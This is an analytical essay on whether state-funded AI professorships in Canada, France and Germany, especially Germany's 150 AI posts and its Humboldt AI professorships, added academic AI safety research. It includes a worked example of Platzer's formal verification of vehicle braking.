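# State-funded AI professorships and academic AI safety research

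## What an AI chair programme is and how it could affect safety research

A state-funded AI chair is a professorship, or a multi-year award attached to one, that a government pays for through a national AI programme. Canada announced its programme in 2017, France and Germany announced theirs in 2018, and Britain followed in 2019 with a research fellowship scheme. All four governments were worried that technology companies, many of them American, were hiring researchers away from universities.

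AI safety developed as a research field during the same years. Its researchers study how AI systems fail in conditions their makers did not foresee, how they arrive at their answers, and whether they pursue the goals people intended. Some holders of AI chairs now work on these questions, but this does not show that the chairs led to the work. A ministry cannot find out whether they did by counting filled posts.

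### What a chair pays for and who picks its subject

A professorship provides a salary, often until retirement, along with the duty to teach and the right to supervise doctoral students. A chair programme adds funding for that person's research. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers do much of the daily work in a computer science group, so their wages tend to be the main cost, followed by computing time and relief from teaching. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019), Pailhès told members of parliament that a French chair was worth between €250,000 and €1 million per researcher. The lower figure covers roughly two doctoral students for three years. He added that the biggest names in the United States, or even Canada, could expect €5 million to €20 million.

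Some AI chair programmes create new posts, which add people to the faculty, while others add funding to existing posts, which may only change how much a professor can do. Germany promised new professorships. Canada and France mostly attached awards to people whom a university or research institute already employed or was about to hire. In its *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018), the French government announced 40 chairs, full-time or part-time, each with a public laboratory that had to share the cost.

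Ministries rarely choose what a professor works on. When a German university creates a post, it fixes the post's official subject, or denomination, such as "machine learning" or "robotics". An appointment committee then chooses among candidates, and therefore among their research programmes. Once appointed, the professor decides what to research, a freedom protected by the German constitution.

The hiring committees' criteria therefore matter. In *Was ist eine Professur für Künstliche Intelligenz?* (2019), the Darmstadt professors Kersting, Peters and Rothkopf complained that the German government had promised 100 AI professorships without explaining what one was. They wrote that a reviewer usually reads a candidate's most important papers, weighs the standing of the conferences and journals that accepted them, and looks at citations, prizes, grants and teaching. Ideally the papers have appeared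 at the general AI conferences, where they compete with work from every branch of the field. They divide the field into eight areas, from problem solving and logic to vision and robotics, and mention fairness and ethics as newer questions, but safety is not one of the eight areas. This would do little harm to a specialist in robustness, since robustness papers go to the same conferences as other machine-learning papers. But in 2019 much of the writing on alignment still took the form of technical reports and online essays, and a candidate with that sort of record would probably have done badly.

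Canada's programme filtered candidates at the nomination stage instead. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which runs the national programme, promised chair holders "the freedom to carry out research, train students, and interact with industry" on its 2018 web page *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. However, only the three national AI institutes could nominate candidates, and a nominee's expertise had to fit the nominating institute's priorities. An institute that prioritised safety could therefore favour safety researchers without any decision by the government. In France, Pailhès explained, an international jury of about a dozen senior researchers judged the institutes' projects, each chair's research programme and the proposed chair holder.

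### Open chairs and targeted grants

All of these chairs are open or nearly open, meaning that the state rewards excellence in AI and lets the holder or the university choose the subject. When the ANR (2018), France's research funding agency, first mentioned the upcoming chairs, it described them as support for "activités d'excellence" across the country and named no topic. With a targeted grant, the funder chooses the subject and researchers apply to work on it. France also used this approach in July 2018, when the government launched an innovation challenge on making systems that use AI secure, certifiable and reliable, with about €30 million over three years and its own programme director.

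The two forms can mix. In its call for French chairs, the ANR (2019) said that the Defence Innovation Agency might co-finance four of them on set themes.

The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) gives the best short argument for funding that isn't tied to particular topics. Nobody, it reasoned, could reliably predict how AI research would develop over the next few years. The government's research strategy would therefore "not be focused on individual approaches or applications" and would build a broad base from which researchers could respond to new developments. The argument has some force for safety research, because a state that had picked its safety topics in 2018 would be unlikely to have picked the behaviour of large language models.

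An open competition tends to reproduce the field as it stands. If few senior researchers work on alignment, few chairs will go to alignment, however important the subject may be. Targeted funding avoids this problem, but applicants can describe their existing work in the words of the call. The results of targeted funding are easier to check, because the funder has stated what it wanted and anyone can see whether the resulting papers address it.

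### The research areas and two ways of counting them

Robustness is how well a model keeps working when its inputs are altered, unusual or designed to cause errors. A model *f* may label a photograph *x* correctly but mislabel a copy in which each pixel differs by an amount no person would notice. Researchers ask whether *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every change *δ* smaller than some bound *ε*, and how to train models for which this holds. A practical robustness question is whether a car maker can train a sign-reading system that still recognises a stop sign with stickers on it.

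Researchers use interpretability methods to find out how a model reaches its outputs. For example, they might ask whether a language model that correctly answers a long addition problem added the numbers or retrieved something it had memorised. The usual term in policy documents is "explainability", which often refers to something more modest, such as giving a rejected loan applicant a reason.

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. When a company trains a model on human ratings, the training rewards answers that raters approve of, which are not always true. One alignment problem is how raters can teach the model to be honest about work too difficult for them to check.

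In formal verification, researchers prove mathematically that a system meets a written specification on every permitted input, including untested ones. For example, an engineer might try to prove that a neural network advising pilots will never recommend a turn towards an approaching aircraft, at any speed and distance within a stated range. The field overlaps with robustness, since one can try to prove the equation above. It is much older than the present interest in AI safety, and many of its practitioners verify ordinary software and chips.

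"Trustworthy AI" is a policy label that covers robustness, explanation, fairness, privacy and certification. For example, a researcher in this area might ask what evidence a bank must produce before an inspector certifies that its lending model treats equally creditworthy men and women alike. A chair with "trustworthy" in its title may involve some, all or none of the work described so far.

A narrow count of safety research includes work on alignment and the risks of advanced AI. A broad count also includes robustness, interpretability and formal verification. Neither includes work that addresses only fairness or privacy.

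The choice between a broad and a narrow count of safety research can decide the answer in advance. If an institute has 30 chair holders, of whom nine work on robustness, interpretability or verification and one works on alignment, a third of them do safety research by the broad count and one in thirty by the narrow count. If the same institute had five professors in the broad group and none in the narrow one before the programme, the broad count has doubled and the narrow count has risen from zero to one. One person's decision to switch topics could explain the narrow increase.

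People disagree about which count to prefer because they disagree about how far the techniques carry over. Those who favour the broad count can point out that attacks first developed against image classifiers later worked, in modified form, against chatbot safeguards, and that interpretability may be one of the few ways to catch a model that conceals what it is doing. Those who favour the narrow count can reply that a more robust vision system is a better product, which industry has its own reasons to pay for, and that it may do nothing for the problem of a capable system with the wrong goals. Both arguments seem right, for different papers. The broad count tends to overstate how much a programme contributes to safety, while the narrow one misses useful work by people who never use the word "alignment".

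### Three routes from a chair to safety research

A programme can affect safety research most visibly by recruiting someone who already does it elsewhere. The evidence would be an appointment date after the programme began, together with earlier publications on the subject from another university or a company. But a professor who moves from Zurich to Berlin takes the research along, so Berlin gains roughly what Zurich loses. The total amount of safety research grows only if the new post comes with more students or computing power than the old one.

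A chair can also let an existing professor change subject. Funding without an assigned topic makes it easier to spend two years on something that may fail. Evidence of such a change would be a publication list with little or no safety work before the award and a growing share after it, preferably in papers whose authors acknowledge the chair's funding. Timing alone is weak evidence, because many researchers, with and without chairs, turned to the safety of language models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The obvious check is to compare the professor with colleagues who had no chair.

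Retention is the hardest route to observe, because a professor who stays keeps the same appointment date and continues to publish. The most telling evidence is a record of a competing offer, such as a letter from a company, a matching raise from the university or a statement made at the time. Universities seldom publish such records, and professors have an incentive to mention offers when negotiating, so their accounts may overstate how likely they were to leave.

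There is better evidence that AI researchers in general were being drawn away. In The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy*, one interviewee recalls an "exodus" of professors and students to the south before 2017. Pailhès said that Google, Facebook and DeepMind had poached many French researchers, and that his government would rather have the companies open laboratories in Paris than see researchers leave for California or London. The German government conceded in its strategy that companies could often offer much better conditions than public employers. This makes it plausible that chairs kept some people in universities, but it doesn't show that any particular safety researcher would have left. Leaving would not always have meant less safety research either, since some company laboratories employ large safety teams. But the university would have lost open publication and the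 students that person would have trained.

None of these routes favours safety. A chair holds on to a specialist in medical imaging just as well.

### Additionality

Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have occurred without the programme. For safety research, it is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, where *Y*₁ is the amount of research with the programme and *Y*₀ is the amount there would have been without it. Only *Y*₁ can be observed.

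Suppose a university decides in the spring of 2018 to hire a specialist in robustness and sets aside money for her salary. In the autumn the government announces a chair programme, and the university nominates her. She wins a chair and publishes twenty papers on robustness over the next five years, all funded by the chair. But she would have held the post and written the same papers without it, so the additionality of those papers is zero. The state's money in effect paid for whatever the university did with the salary money it no longer needed, which might be a second professor or a new roof.

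If the chair also paid for two doctoral students whom she could not otherwise have hired, and they wrote five of the twenty papers, the programme may have added up to five papers. Even then, the students might have written something similar in another group.

One can make three separate claims about a piece of safety research: that a chair holder did it, that the chair paid for it, and that it would not exist without the programme. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, but official language blurs them. The OECD's 2024 review of Germany, for example, reported that the country had established 150 "additional" AI professorships, but this figure counted posts funded by particular federal measures, including any that might have existed anyway. Pailhès was more careful, telling parliament that one can check whether the state has launched its actions or ask about their impact, which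 depends on many things besides the government.

### Founding aims, 2017 to 2019

Canada, France and Germany all gave reasons for creating AI chairs, and safety research was not one of them.

In its March 2017 budget, the Government of Canada (2017) set aside 125 million Canadian dollars for a national AI strategy "to retain and attract top academic talent" and to train more graduate students. It argued on economic grounds that Canadian ideas were in demand abroad and that "activity needs to remain in Canada to harness the benefits". The passage on AI contains nothing about safety. A year later CIFAR listed four goals for the strategy, including leadership on the "economic, ethical, policy and legal implications" of AI. It assigned this work to working groups under a separate programme on AI and society. The nearest thing to a sign of interest in safety is the presence of Victoria Krakovna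 on the strategy's eight-member scientific advisory committee. She is a DeepMind researcher who works on AI safety and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

President Emmanuel Macron presented France's AI strategy on 29 March 2018, and the research plan followed in November. The government wanted France to have a lasting place among the top five countries in AI and to lead European research. It hoped the chairs would persuade the best people to settle in France permanently. The call for applications, ANR's *Chaires de recherche et d'enseignement en intelligence artificielle* (2019), lists its keywords as keeping and attracting academics, and international competitiveness. The plan also funded safety work in the broad sense, through a challenge on secure and certifiable AI, but that money was separate from the chairs.

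Germany's strategy, also published in November 2018, came closest to naming the research areas. The government promised "at least 100 additional professorships" to give AI a firm footing in universities. It also promised to fund research into transparent and explainable systems, arguing that people would not otherwise trust them, and to make AI systems more resilient against attack, for instance through redundancy and conventionally programmed emergency software. It did not tie either of these pledges to the professorships. The government limited the whole strategy to "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve specific problems, and excluded "strong" AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Explainability and robustness fit within those limits, but much of what the narrow count covers does not.

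In February 2019 Germany's research ministry told the Bundestag that the competition the country faced was first of all for talent (German Federal Government, 2019). Britain launched the Turing AI Fellowships the same year, also to keep and attract leading researchers.

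## Germany's 150 AI professorships: how they were counted and who chose their subjects

Germany's federal government promised at least 100 additional AI professorships, and five years later it reported 150. More than half came from a general programme for young academics, which the federal and state governments had agreed in 2016, before Germany had an AI strategy. Universities chose the subjects. There seems to be no public list of all 150 subjects, so it is hard to tell how many of the professors work on robustness, interpretability or alignment.

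### From 100 to 150

The government had set itself a deadline of 2025. In September 2020 the research minister, Anja Karliczek, reported 28 filled posts. According to the OECD, the ministry reached 100 in 2022 and 150 by 2023. The Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German expert network on AI, gives the same total for July 2024 and the same five sources of posts:

| Source of the posts | Posts | Share |
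|---|---|---|
| Humboldt professorships for AI | 18 | 12% |
| AI competence centres | 24 | 16% |
| Tenure-track programme | 85 | 57% |
| German Research Foundation (DFG) programmes | 8 | 5% |
| Joint appointments with research institutes outside the universities | 15 | 10% |

A Humboldt professorship is a research prize that German universities use to recruit researchers from abroad. The competence centres are AI research centres at universities, which the federal government and the host states fund together. The tenure-track programme helps universities hire junior professors, who move to a permanent chair if they do well in a probationary period. It is less clear what the eight DFG posts are, because the DFG's *Funding Related to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes an initiative for up to 45 junior research groups and eight research units, but no professorships.

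The figures add up, but the dates are less consistent. The number of posts at the competence centres is 24 in both 2023 and July 2024, yet the centre in Dresden and Leipzig filled three chairs between April and June 2024. Either the ministry counted posts that were funded but not yet filled, or nobody had updated the number. The Humboldt figure has since changed. In December 2025 the federal government told parliament that universities had filled 20 of these professorships from 2020 to 2024 (Bundesregierung, 2025).

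The only route created specifically for AI professors was meant to fill 30 posts by October 2024 but fell a third short. The overall total of 150 exceeded the promised 100 only because it included 85 tenure-track posts. Without them, the total would have been 65.

The network also reports that the 150 professors work at 49 universities, that 38 are women and that 54 came from abroad. The other 96 were presumably already working in Germany. Some will have won their first professorship, which adds a research group to the country, and others may have moved from another German professorship.

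### The dispute over the first 28 posts

In the autumn of 2020, Anna Christmann, a Green member of parliament, asked the ministry to name the first 28 professors. In the reply (Deutscher Bundestag, 2020), a junior minister referred to an annex listing the posts and explained how the ministry had counted them. It counted posts that universities had filled since November 2018 with money from its own programmes, including programmes open to every subject, as long as the post had some connection with AI. The junior minister also mentioned two professorships that the state of North Rhine-Westphalia had funded in Bochum alongside a federally supported research cluster on cybersecurity.

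The right-wing party AfD then asked its own questions. It cited a press report that the ministry had "borrowed" 15 of the 28 posts from the tenure-track programme, and complained that the other 13 had only the loosest connection with AI. Its example was a chair in civil law, technology law and IT law at the Humboldt University in Berlin.

In its *Zwischenbilanz bei der Berufung von 100 zusätzlichen KI-Professuren*, dated November 2020, the German government confirmed that 15 posts came from the tenure-track programme. It argued that leaving out established programmes would distort the picture, because it had funded AI for many years and the 2018 strategy was a framework for existing programmes as well as new ones. It did not comment on the law chair. However, it had told another party, the liberal FDP, two weeks earlier that it agreed with putting AI professorships in law and business faculties,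 so the law chair was probably not a clerical error.

The government's reply is reasonable if the question is how many AI professors federal money supports, but it is a much weaker defence of the word "additional". The federal and state governments had agreed in 2016 to fund up to 1,000 tenure-track professorships, with up to €1 billion of federal money between 2017 and 2032. These posts were new to the universities, but they would have existed without an AI strategy.

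The strategy may still have influenced the subjects of the 85 professorships, even though the posts were coming anyway. A university with an unfilled tenure-track post in 2018 may have advertised it in machine learning instead of databases because AI had become a national priority. This could have happened with none of the 85 or with most of them, and the government has published nothing that would narrow the range.

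The Humboldt professorships and the competence centres, which together account for 42 posts, are easier to credit to the strategy, though at least one case is doubtful. Huber, Huth and Alsabah, writing for the digital industry association Bitkom in *KI-Forschung in Deutschland* (2020), described a Tübingen professor whose recruitment through the ordinary Humboldt programme was settled before the AI strategy came out. The foundation then moved the award to the new AI line, which in their view created no additional AI professorship. The government did not dispute the order of events, but replied that the selection committee had formally confirmed the choice in autumn 2019 because the professor fitted the new line.

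The funding figures have the same problem. When the AfD asked which budget lines paid for the 100 professorships, the government listed €4.0 million for the Humboldt professorships in 2020, €23.7 million for the competence centres and €55.8 million for the tenure-track programme. But the last figure was the federal budget for the whole programme, across all subjects. If AI's share of the money matched its share of the posts, 85 of 1,000, it would have been under €5 million.

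### The missing baseline

Working out how many AI professors the strategy added requires knowing how many were being hired before it. The FDP asked how many AI posts had been advertised and filled in the previous five years, and the government replied that it did not know.

As a rough baseline, Huber and colleagues found about 200 AI professors at German universities in 2020, with a combined staff of about 1,700. They counted only chairs with AI as their main subject and left out law, the social sciences and universities of applied sciences, so they would have excluded the Berlin law chair in the government's count. The 150 therefore can't be added to the 200 to measure growth, especially since the 200 may already include some of the first 28.

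Huber and colleagues also argued that established professors would have the best chance of winning the new posts and would leave vacancies behind them. Jan Peters of Darmstadt had said that 15 AI professorships stood empty at the end of 2018 for lack of suitable candidates. If a Bremen specialist in verification takes a new chair in Munich and Bremen cannot find a successor, the official count rises by one while the number of verification specialists in Germany stays the same.

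The FDP asked how the government would prevent such reshuffling. The government answered that the Humboldt professorships were for candidates from abroad and that its measures as a whole were meant to raise the total number of AI professors. This eases the concern for the Humboldt posts, but the answer barely covers the tenure-track posts and the competence centres.

When asked in 2025 how many AI experts trained in Germany had left the country, the federal government replied that it had no data.

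### Why the federal government did not choose the subjects

The German constitution makes the 16 states responsible for universities. A chair is normally a post in a state's public service, so the state and the university must agree to create it, fund it long term and define its official subject. The federal government can offer a prize, start-up money or project grants. It told the FDP that it did not fund the chairs themselves and had no part in advertising or filling them.

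The FDP had also asked which subjects the new chairs covered and who had set the criteria for choosing them. The government said it had no information about the design of the job advertisements. For the posts already filled, it said only that their designated subjects matched the strategy's aim of establishing AI broadly and across disciplines. Almost any mix of subjects would fit that aim, including one with no safety research.

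At least one state government had no better information. A Green member of the North Rhine-Westphalian parliament asked how many AI professorships the state had, where they were and who paid for them. In *Wie viele Professuren für Künstliche Intelligenz oder Maschinelles Lernen gibt es* (Landesregierung Nordrhein-Westfalen, 2021), the science minister replied that "AI professorship" had no agreed meaning and that the state held no specific data on such posts. She added that there had not been time to survey the universities, which were free to decide the focus of new posts. Kersting and his colleagues had complained about the lack of a definition two years earlier.

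The federal government had no legal means of writing its promises about explainable and resilient systems into a professorship's official subject, so a safety agenda would have had to come from individual faculties. A computer science department could create a post in explainable AI and might get federal help with it, but it could get the same help by advertising for "scalable data analytics" when it needed someone to teach databases.

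The federal government could still tie a prize to a field and leave nominations to universities, as it did when it limited a line of Humboldt professorships to AI. In June 2019 it also started a programme for AI research groups led by women. A prize for work on robustness or alignment would have raised no greater constitutional difficulty than these did. The division of powers therefore explains why the government could not order a university to create a chair in alignment, but not why it offered no money for one. More likely reasons are its stated preference for a broad research base and the low profile of alignment in German policy in 2018.

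The FDP asked whether the government would expand the tenure-track programme for AI. The government declined, explaining that the programme existed to establish a new career path and that its designers had deliberately not tied it to any discipline. The programme supplied 57% of the posts in Germany's AI count, though it was not designed to favour AI or any branch of it.

### What is known about the subjects

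The public breakdown of the 150 posts shows how they were funded and how they were distributed among universities. Classifying them properly by subject would require each post's official subject and, better still, each professor's publications, because a title such as "machine learning" can cover almost any kind of AI research.

ScaDS.AI, the competence centre in Dresden and Leipzig, lists six professors on its web page *AI Professorships* who took up their chairs between April 2022 and April 2026. Their subjects are scalable software architectures for data analytics, knowledge-aware AI, machine learning for spatial understanding, data privacy and security, multimodal machine learning, and computer vision. None of these titles belongs in the narrow count, and none clearly belongs in the broad count, since data privacy is outside it and security need not concern the behaviour of AI models.

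The professors' own descriptions change the result. Alexander Binder, the professor of multimodal machine learning, writes about using explainable AI to discover unexpected behaviour in models. He is interested in shortcuts, which are patterns in the data that let a model reach the right answer for the wrong reason. A model might recognise a disease from a hospital's mark on the X-ray, for example. This is interpretability research, so it belongs in the broad count. Martin Weigert, who works on spatial understanding, wants to address problems that limit the robustness of machine learning in practice. Kai Lawonn, the professor of computer vision, wants to make AI visually understandable and trustworthy, especially in medicine. Their papers would determine whether their work belongs in the broad count too.

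None of the centre's professors is a safety professor by title, but one and perhaps three are by their own descriptions, all in the broad count. Binder started in May 2025, after the last published count, so he cannot be one of the 150 unless the ministry counted his post before anyone filled it. A press release carried by idw, a German science news service, lists understanding AI methods and trust in their results among the centre's aims. Those aims may have encouraged such appointments, though they would also fit much ordinary AI research.

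Germany's publicly funded junior research groups in AI offer another clue. They are not professorships, but many of their leaders are at the career stage when people apply for tenure-track posts, and the Plattform Lernende Systeme does publish the groups' topics. Of 65 groups, three have titles that clearly fit the broad count. They cover interpretable models for decision-making, explainable AI for time series and robust computer vision. About seven more are borderline, such as groups on trustworthy reinforcement learning and "correctable" AI. None of the titles mentions alignment or the risks of advanced AI.

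That is between 5% and 15% for the broad count. If the same share held for the 150 professorships, then as a rough guess between 7 and 23 of them would be in safety research broadly understood. The true number could be higher, because titles seem to understate the amount of such work, as with the Dresden and Leipzig chairs, or lower, because the 150 include posts such as the law chair. For the narrow count, there is no evidence of safety research in the titles, although a professor of machine learning could have taken up alignment since being appointed.

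### What the evaluations measured

The GWK, the body in which the federal and state governments coordinate science policy, announced the results of the first evaluation of the tenure-track programme in *Erste Evaluation des Programms zur Förderung des wissenschaftlichen Nachwuchses* (2024). The consultancy Technopolis and the German higher education research centre DZHW carried out the evaluation and found that universities had filled 971 of the 1,000 posts. The 85 AI posts are therefore about 9% of those filled.

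The evaluators examined what the programme was meant to change. They reported that German academia had become more attractive, equal opportunities had improved and academics could combine work and family more easily. Tenure-track professors took up their posts on average 7.3 years earlier than people who went straight to a permanent chair. None of the announced findings concerns the subjects the professors study. This is sensible for a programme open to all disciplines, but it means the evaluators announced nothing about what the largest group in the AI count had done for AI. Two more evaluations are due before the programme ends in 2032.

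In June 2019, an international scientific board assessed the competence centres' plans for expanding research, organisation and staff. It approved the plans and gave each centre its own recommendations. The government then decided to double the centres' project funding until 2022 and to seek permanent funding together with the host states. In its reply to the AfD, the government did not describe the recommendations, but it promised that a later evaluation would take them into account. The board could not have known what the new professors would work on, because it was judging plans and most of the professors had not yet arrived.

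### Bavaria's separate programme

Bavaria created its own AI professorships at the same time. According to the trade fair Hannover Messe, the state set aside €600 million for 100 posts, an average of €6 million each. It assigned the first 50 by location: 22 to Munich, ten each to Würzburg and Ingolstadt, and eight to Erlangen. Institutions were to compete for the other 50.

The state government decided where half of the posts would go, which gave it more influence than the federal government had. A state can also negotiate the subjects of professorships directly with its universities. But the published breakdown of the first 50 posts is by city, so it does not show whether Bavaria used that influence to favour any branch of AI. In the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Hightech Agenda Bayern* (2022), the science minister reported that universities had filled about 300 of 1,000 new professorships,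 but that total covers far more than AI.

The Bavarian programme makes the effect of the federal one harder to isolate. Huber and colleagues calculated that the two promises together would more than double the number of AI professors in Germany, and noted that German universities had recently been adding only about 640 professors a year in all subjects. The two programmes were bound to compete for some of the same people. If a professor moved from Berlin to Munich and Berlin filled the vacancy with a federally funded tenure-track professor, both governments could count a new post, though Germany would have gained at most one professor.

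## Germany's Humboldt Professorships for AI: what the recruits work on

The holders of the Humboldt Professorships for AI are a small part of Germany's 150 AI professors, but their names and subjects are public, so anyone can check what they work on. Nineteen researchers had received the award by May 2025. Three of them work mainly on safety in the broad sense, and none works mainly on alignment. All three had started this work before they moved to Germany.

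### How the award works

The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which the federal government funds to bring foreign researchers to Germany, gives up to ten Humboldt Professorships a year in any subject. In *Alexander von Humboldt Professorships for Artificial Intelligence coming* (2019), it announced up to 30 more for AI by 2024, or six a year. The award is worth €5 million over five years for experimental researchers and €3.5 million for theorists. Holders can normally take up to €180,000 a year of it as salary. Taking the full salary leaves €4.1 million of the larger award for staff and equipment.

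Researchers cannot apply themselves. A German university must nominate them, and they must be working abroad, though they may be German citizens. The Humboldt Foundation's *Alexander von Humboldt-Professur für Künstliche Intelligenz* requires the university to explain how the nominee would strengthen its profile and how it will keep the person after the award ends, usually with a permanent chair. An independent committee decides after outside experts have reviewed the nomination. A university could base its case on building up safety research, but the rules give such nominations no advantage.

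The foundation's list of suitable subjects includes machine learning, planning, robotics and AI hardware, but not safety. It also welcomed nominees who study AI from a philosophical, social or legal perspective. The foundation wrote in its guidance for reviewers, *Alexander von Humboldt Professorship for Artificial Intelligence*, that research should aim at "fundamental understanding and explainability" of machine decisions, or develop or improve widely used AI methods. This comes closer to covering safety because interpretability research would qualify, but so would work on making image search faster.

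Universities could also nominate someone they were already hiring, and some of those appointments might have gone ahead without the award.

### Thirty places, about twenty professors

The Humboldt Foundation named the first seven holders in *International research stars receive awards in Berlin* (2022), seven more in *Alexander von Humboldt Professorships to be awarded on 11 May in Berlin* (2023) and another four in *Alexander von Humboldt Professorships to be awarded on 13 May in Berlin* (2024), which matches the official count of 18 in July 2024. The lawyer Sandra Wachter became the nineteenth in 2025, and *Award ceremony for the Alexander von Humboldt Professorships on 5 May* (2025) calls her professorship the last. The foundation's *Dossier* on AI and the government's reply to parliament both refer to 20 holders, but the ceremonies account for only 19. Either way, about a third of the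 30 places stayed empty.

Refusals explain some of the gap. The committee picked Sven Koenig for Ulm in autumn 2021 and Thomas Strohmer for Cologne the following spring, according to two Humboldt Foundation announcements, both titled *New Alexander von Humboldt Professors selected*. Neither Koenig nor Strohmer appears at a later ceremony. In the second announcement, the foundation added that another AI candidate, whom it did not name, had accepted an offer to stay abroad.

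But the committee never chose a candidate for most of the unfilled places. It approved nine AI professorships in 2021 and only one in 2024. The programme was short of nominations, which only universities could make. Across all subjects, nominations fell from 39 in 2021 to 23 in 2024, and nominations of computer scientists fell from eight to three, according to the Humboldt Foundation's *Jahresbericht 2024* (2025). Because places were unfilled, a good nominee in AI safety would not have displaced anyone in another branch of AI.

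Some of the 19 AI awards may not have been additional to the ordinary ones. The foundation moved the award of Peter Dayan, a neuroscientist at Tübingen, from the ordinary programme to the AI line. Heike Vallery, who builds rehabilitation robots, seems to be a similar case. The foundation listed her under the ordinary award when it announced her selection in 2022 and under the AI award a year later.

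### The nineteen holders

The table gives each professorship's official subject, or the holder's field where no official subject is known. The last column is based on the holder's publications, because the official subjects are often too broad to be useful.

| Holder | From | To | Subject | Safety research (broad count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| André Platzer | Carnegie Mellon | Karlsruhe | Logic of autonomous dynamical systems | Main subject |
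| Angela Schoellig | Toronto | TU Munich | Robotics and AI | Main subject |
| Marcus Rohrbach | Meta AI | TU Darmstadt | Multimodal reliable AI | Main subject |
| Holger Hoos | Leiden | Aachen | AI methodology | Part of the work |
| Stefanie Jegelka | MIT | TU Munich | AI | Part of the work |
| Vincent C. Müller | Eindhoven | Erlangen | Theory and ethics of AI | Ethics |
| Aimee van Wynsberghe | Delft | Bonn | Applied ethics of AI | Ethics |
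| Sandra Wachter | Oxford | Potsdam | Law | Law |
| Peter Dayan | University College London | Tübingen | AI and neuroscience | Little or none |
| Hector Geffner | Barcelona | Aachen | Machine learning and deduction | Little or none |
| Yaochu Jin | Surrey | Bielefeld | Nature-inspired AI | Little or none |
| Sayan Mukherjee | Duke | Leipzig | AI | Little or none |
| Peter N. Robinson | Jackson Laboratory | Berlin | Computational biology | Little or none |
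| Daniel Rückert | Imperial College London | TU Munich | AI in medicine | Little or none |
| Suvrit Sra | MIT | TU Munich | AI | Little or none |
| Radu Timofte | ETH Zurich | Würzburg | AI and computer vision | Little or none |
| Heike Vallery | Delft | Aachen | AI in control engineering | Little or none |
| Ingmar Weber | Hamad Bin Khalifa | Saarland | AI and societal computing | Little or none |
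| Angela Yu | San Diego | TU Darmstadt | Computational neuroscience | Little or none |

Hoos's safety research is easy to overlook because his title is "AI methodology" and he is best known for work on choosing and tuning algorithms. In *Speeding up neural network robustness verification* (2022), König, Hoos and van Rijn applied those techniques to programs that prove whether a small change to an image can alter a network's answer. They began this work at Leiden and continued it after Hoos moved to Aachen.

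Jegelka and Sra both came from MIT and have the same official subject, but they work on different problems. *Humboldt Professorship for Stefanie Jegelka and Suvrit Sra* (2024), published by the Munich machine learning research centre MCML, lists their fields as the foundations of deep neural networks and resource-aware machine learning. Some of Jegelka's theory concerns what networks do with inputs unlike anything in their training data, which is a robustness question. Sra works mostly on optimisation, the mathematics of training models efficiently.

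The categories "part of the work" and "little or none" are hard to separate. In Rückert's field, medical imaging, many models fail on scans from hospitals outside their training data, and most researchers who have published many machine-learning papers have written something on robustness.

Three of the 19 holders make up 16%, and five make up 26%. The rough guess for all 150 professors, based on the titles of junior research groups, was 5% to 15%. The share here is probably higher partly because this count used publications, which reveal safety work that isn't mentioned in titles. With only 19 people, each one also changes the result by about five percentage points.

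### André Platzer: proving that a vehicle will stop

Platzer applies formal verification to computer-controlled machines such as trains, aircraft and surgical robots. He describes a machine's motion with equations and its controller as a program, then proves that no run of this combined model can reach an unsafe state. He developed a logic for writing these proofs, and the open-source program KeYmaera X checks them.

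A car that must stop before a certain point is a simple example. Let *x* be the car's position, *v* its speed, *m* the point it must not pass and *b* the rate at which it brakes. The car can stop in time as long as

*v*² ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*).

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and slowing by 5 metres per second every second needs 400 ÷ 10 = 40 metres to stop.

The proof that this condition is enough rests on how fast each side of the inequality changes while the car brakes. The speed falls at rate *b*, so *v*² falls at rate 2*bv*. The remaining distance shrinks at rate *v*, so 2*b*(*m* − *x*) also falls at rate 2*bv*. The inequality therefore stays true if it was true at the start. Since *v*² can't be negative, 2*b*(*m* − *x*) can't be negative either, so the car has not passed *m*. The proof doesn't require calculating where the car is at any given moment, which is useful because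 the equations for an aircraft often have no simple solution.

A real controller also has to decide when the car may speed up. Suppose it makes a decision every *ε* seconds and can accelerate at rate *A*. Before it accelerates, it must make sure that there will still be room to brake at the next decision:

*v*² + (*A* + *b*)(*Aε*² + 2*εv*) ≤ 2*b*(*m* − *x*).

If the same car can accelerate by 2 metres per second every second and its controller decides ten times a second, it may speed up only if at least 42.8 metres remain, and otherwise it must brake. Either way, the first inequality still holds at the next decision, so the car stays safe however many decisions follow.

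The proof covers every combination of speed and distance that satisfies the condition, and a drive of any length. It assumes that the brakes deliver at least *b*. On ice, where *b* might be 1 instead of 5, the car would need 200 metres to stop. The proof also assumes that the sensors measure position and speed correctly, that the software in the car matches the program in the proof, and that the car has the right *m*. If the camera misses a stop line, the car will drive over it even though the proof is valid.

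Platzer had worked on these gaps before he left the United States. *ModelPlex* (2016), which he wrote with Stefan Mitsch, shows how to turn a proof into a monitor that compares the machine's actual motion with the equations and switches to a safe action when they disagree. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), by Nathan Fulton and Platzer, presents a method that lets a learning program experiment only with actions that a proven condition allows.

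When it announced Platzer's appointment, KIT (2022) described KeYmaera X as a tool already in use and credited his research with making rail traffic, air traffic and medical robots safer. Platzer had been at Carnegie Mellon since 2008, so the award moved an existing research programme to Germany, where he set up a new institute for the reliability of autonomous systems.

The research has gone further since the move. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), Samuel Teuber of KIT, Mitsch and Platzer proved that a given neural network always obeys conditions like the one for the car. One test case was a network that instructs pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. They proved it safe in two scenarios and mapped where its advice was unsafe in others. This work follows naturally from the 2018 paper, and Platzer might well have done it in Pittsburgh,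 though perhaps not with Teuber.

This work's contribution to alignment is less clear, because Platzer's method needs a formula for the unsafe state. Such a formula is easy to write for "the car is past the line", but nobody has a comparable one for "the chatbot has misled its user".

### Angela Schoellig and Marcus Rohrbach

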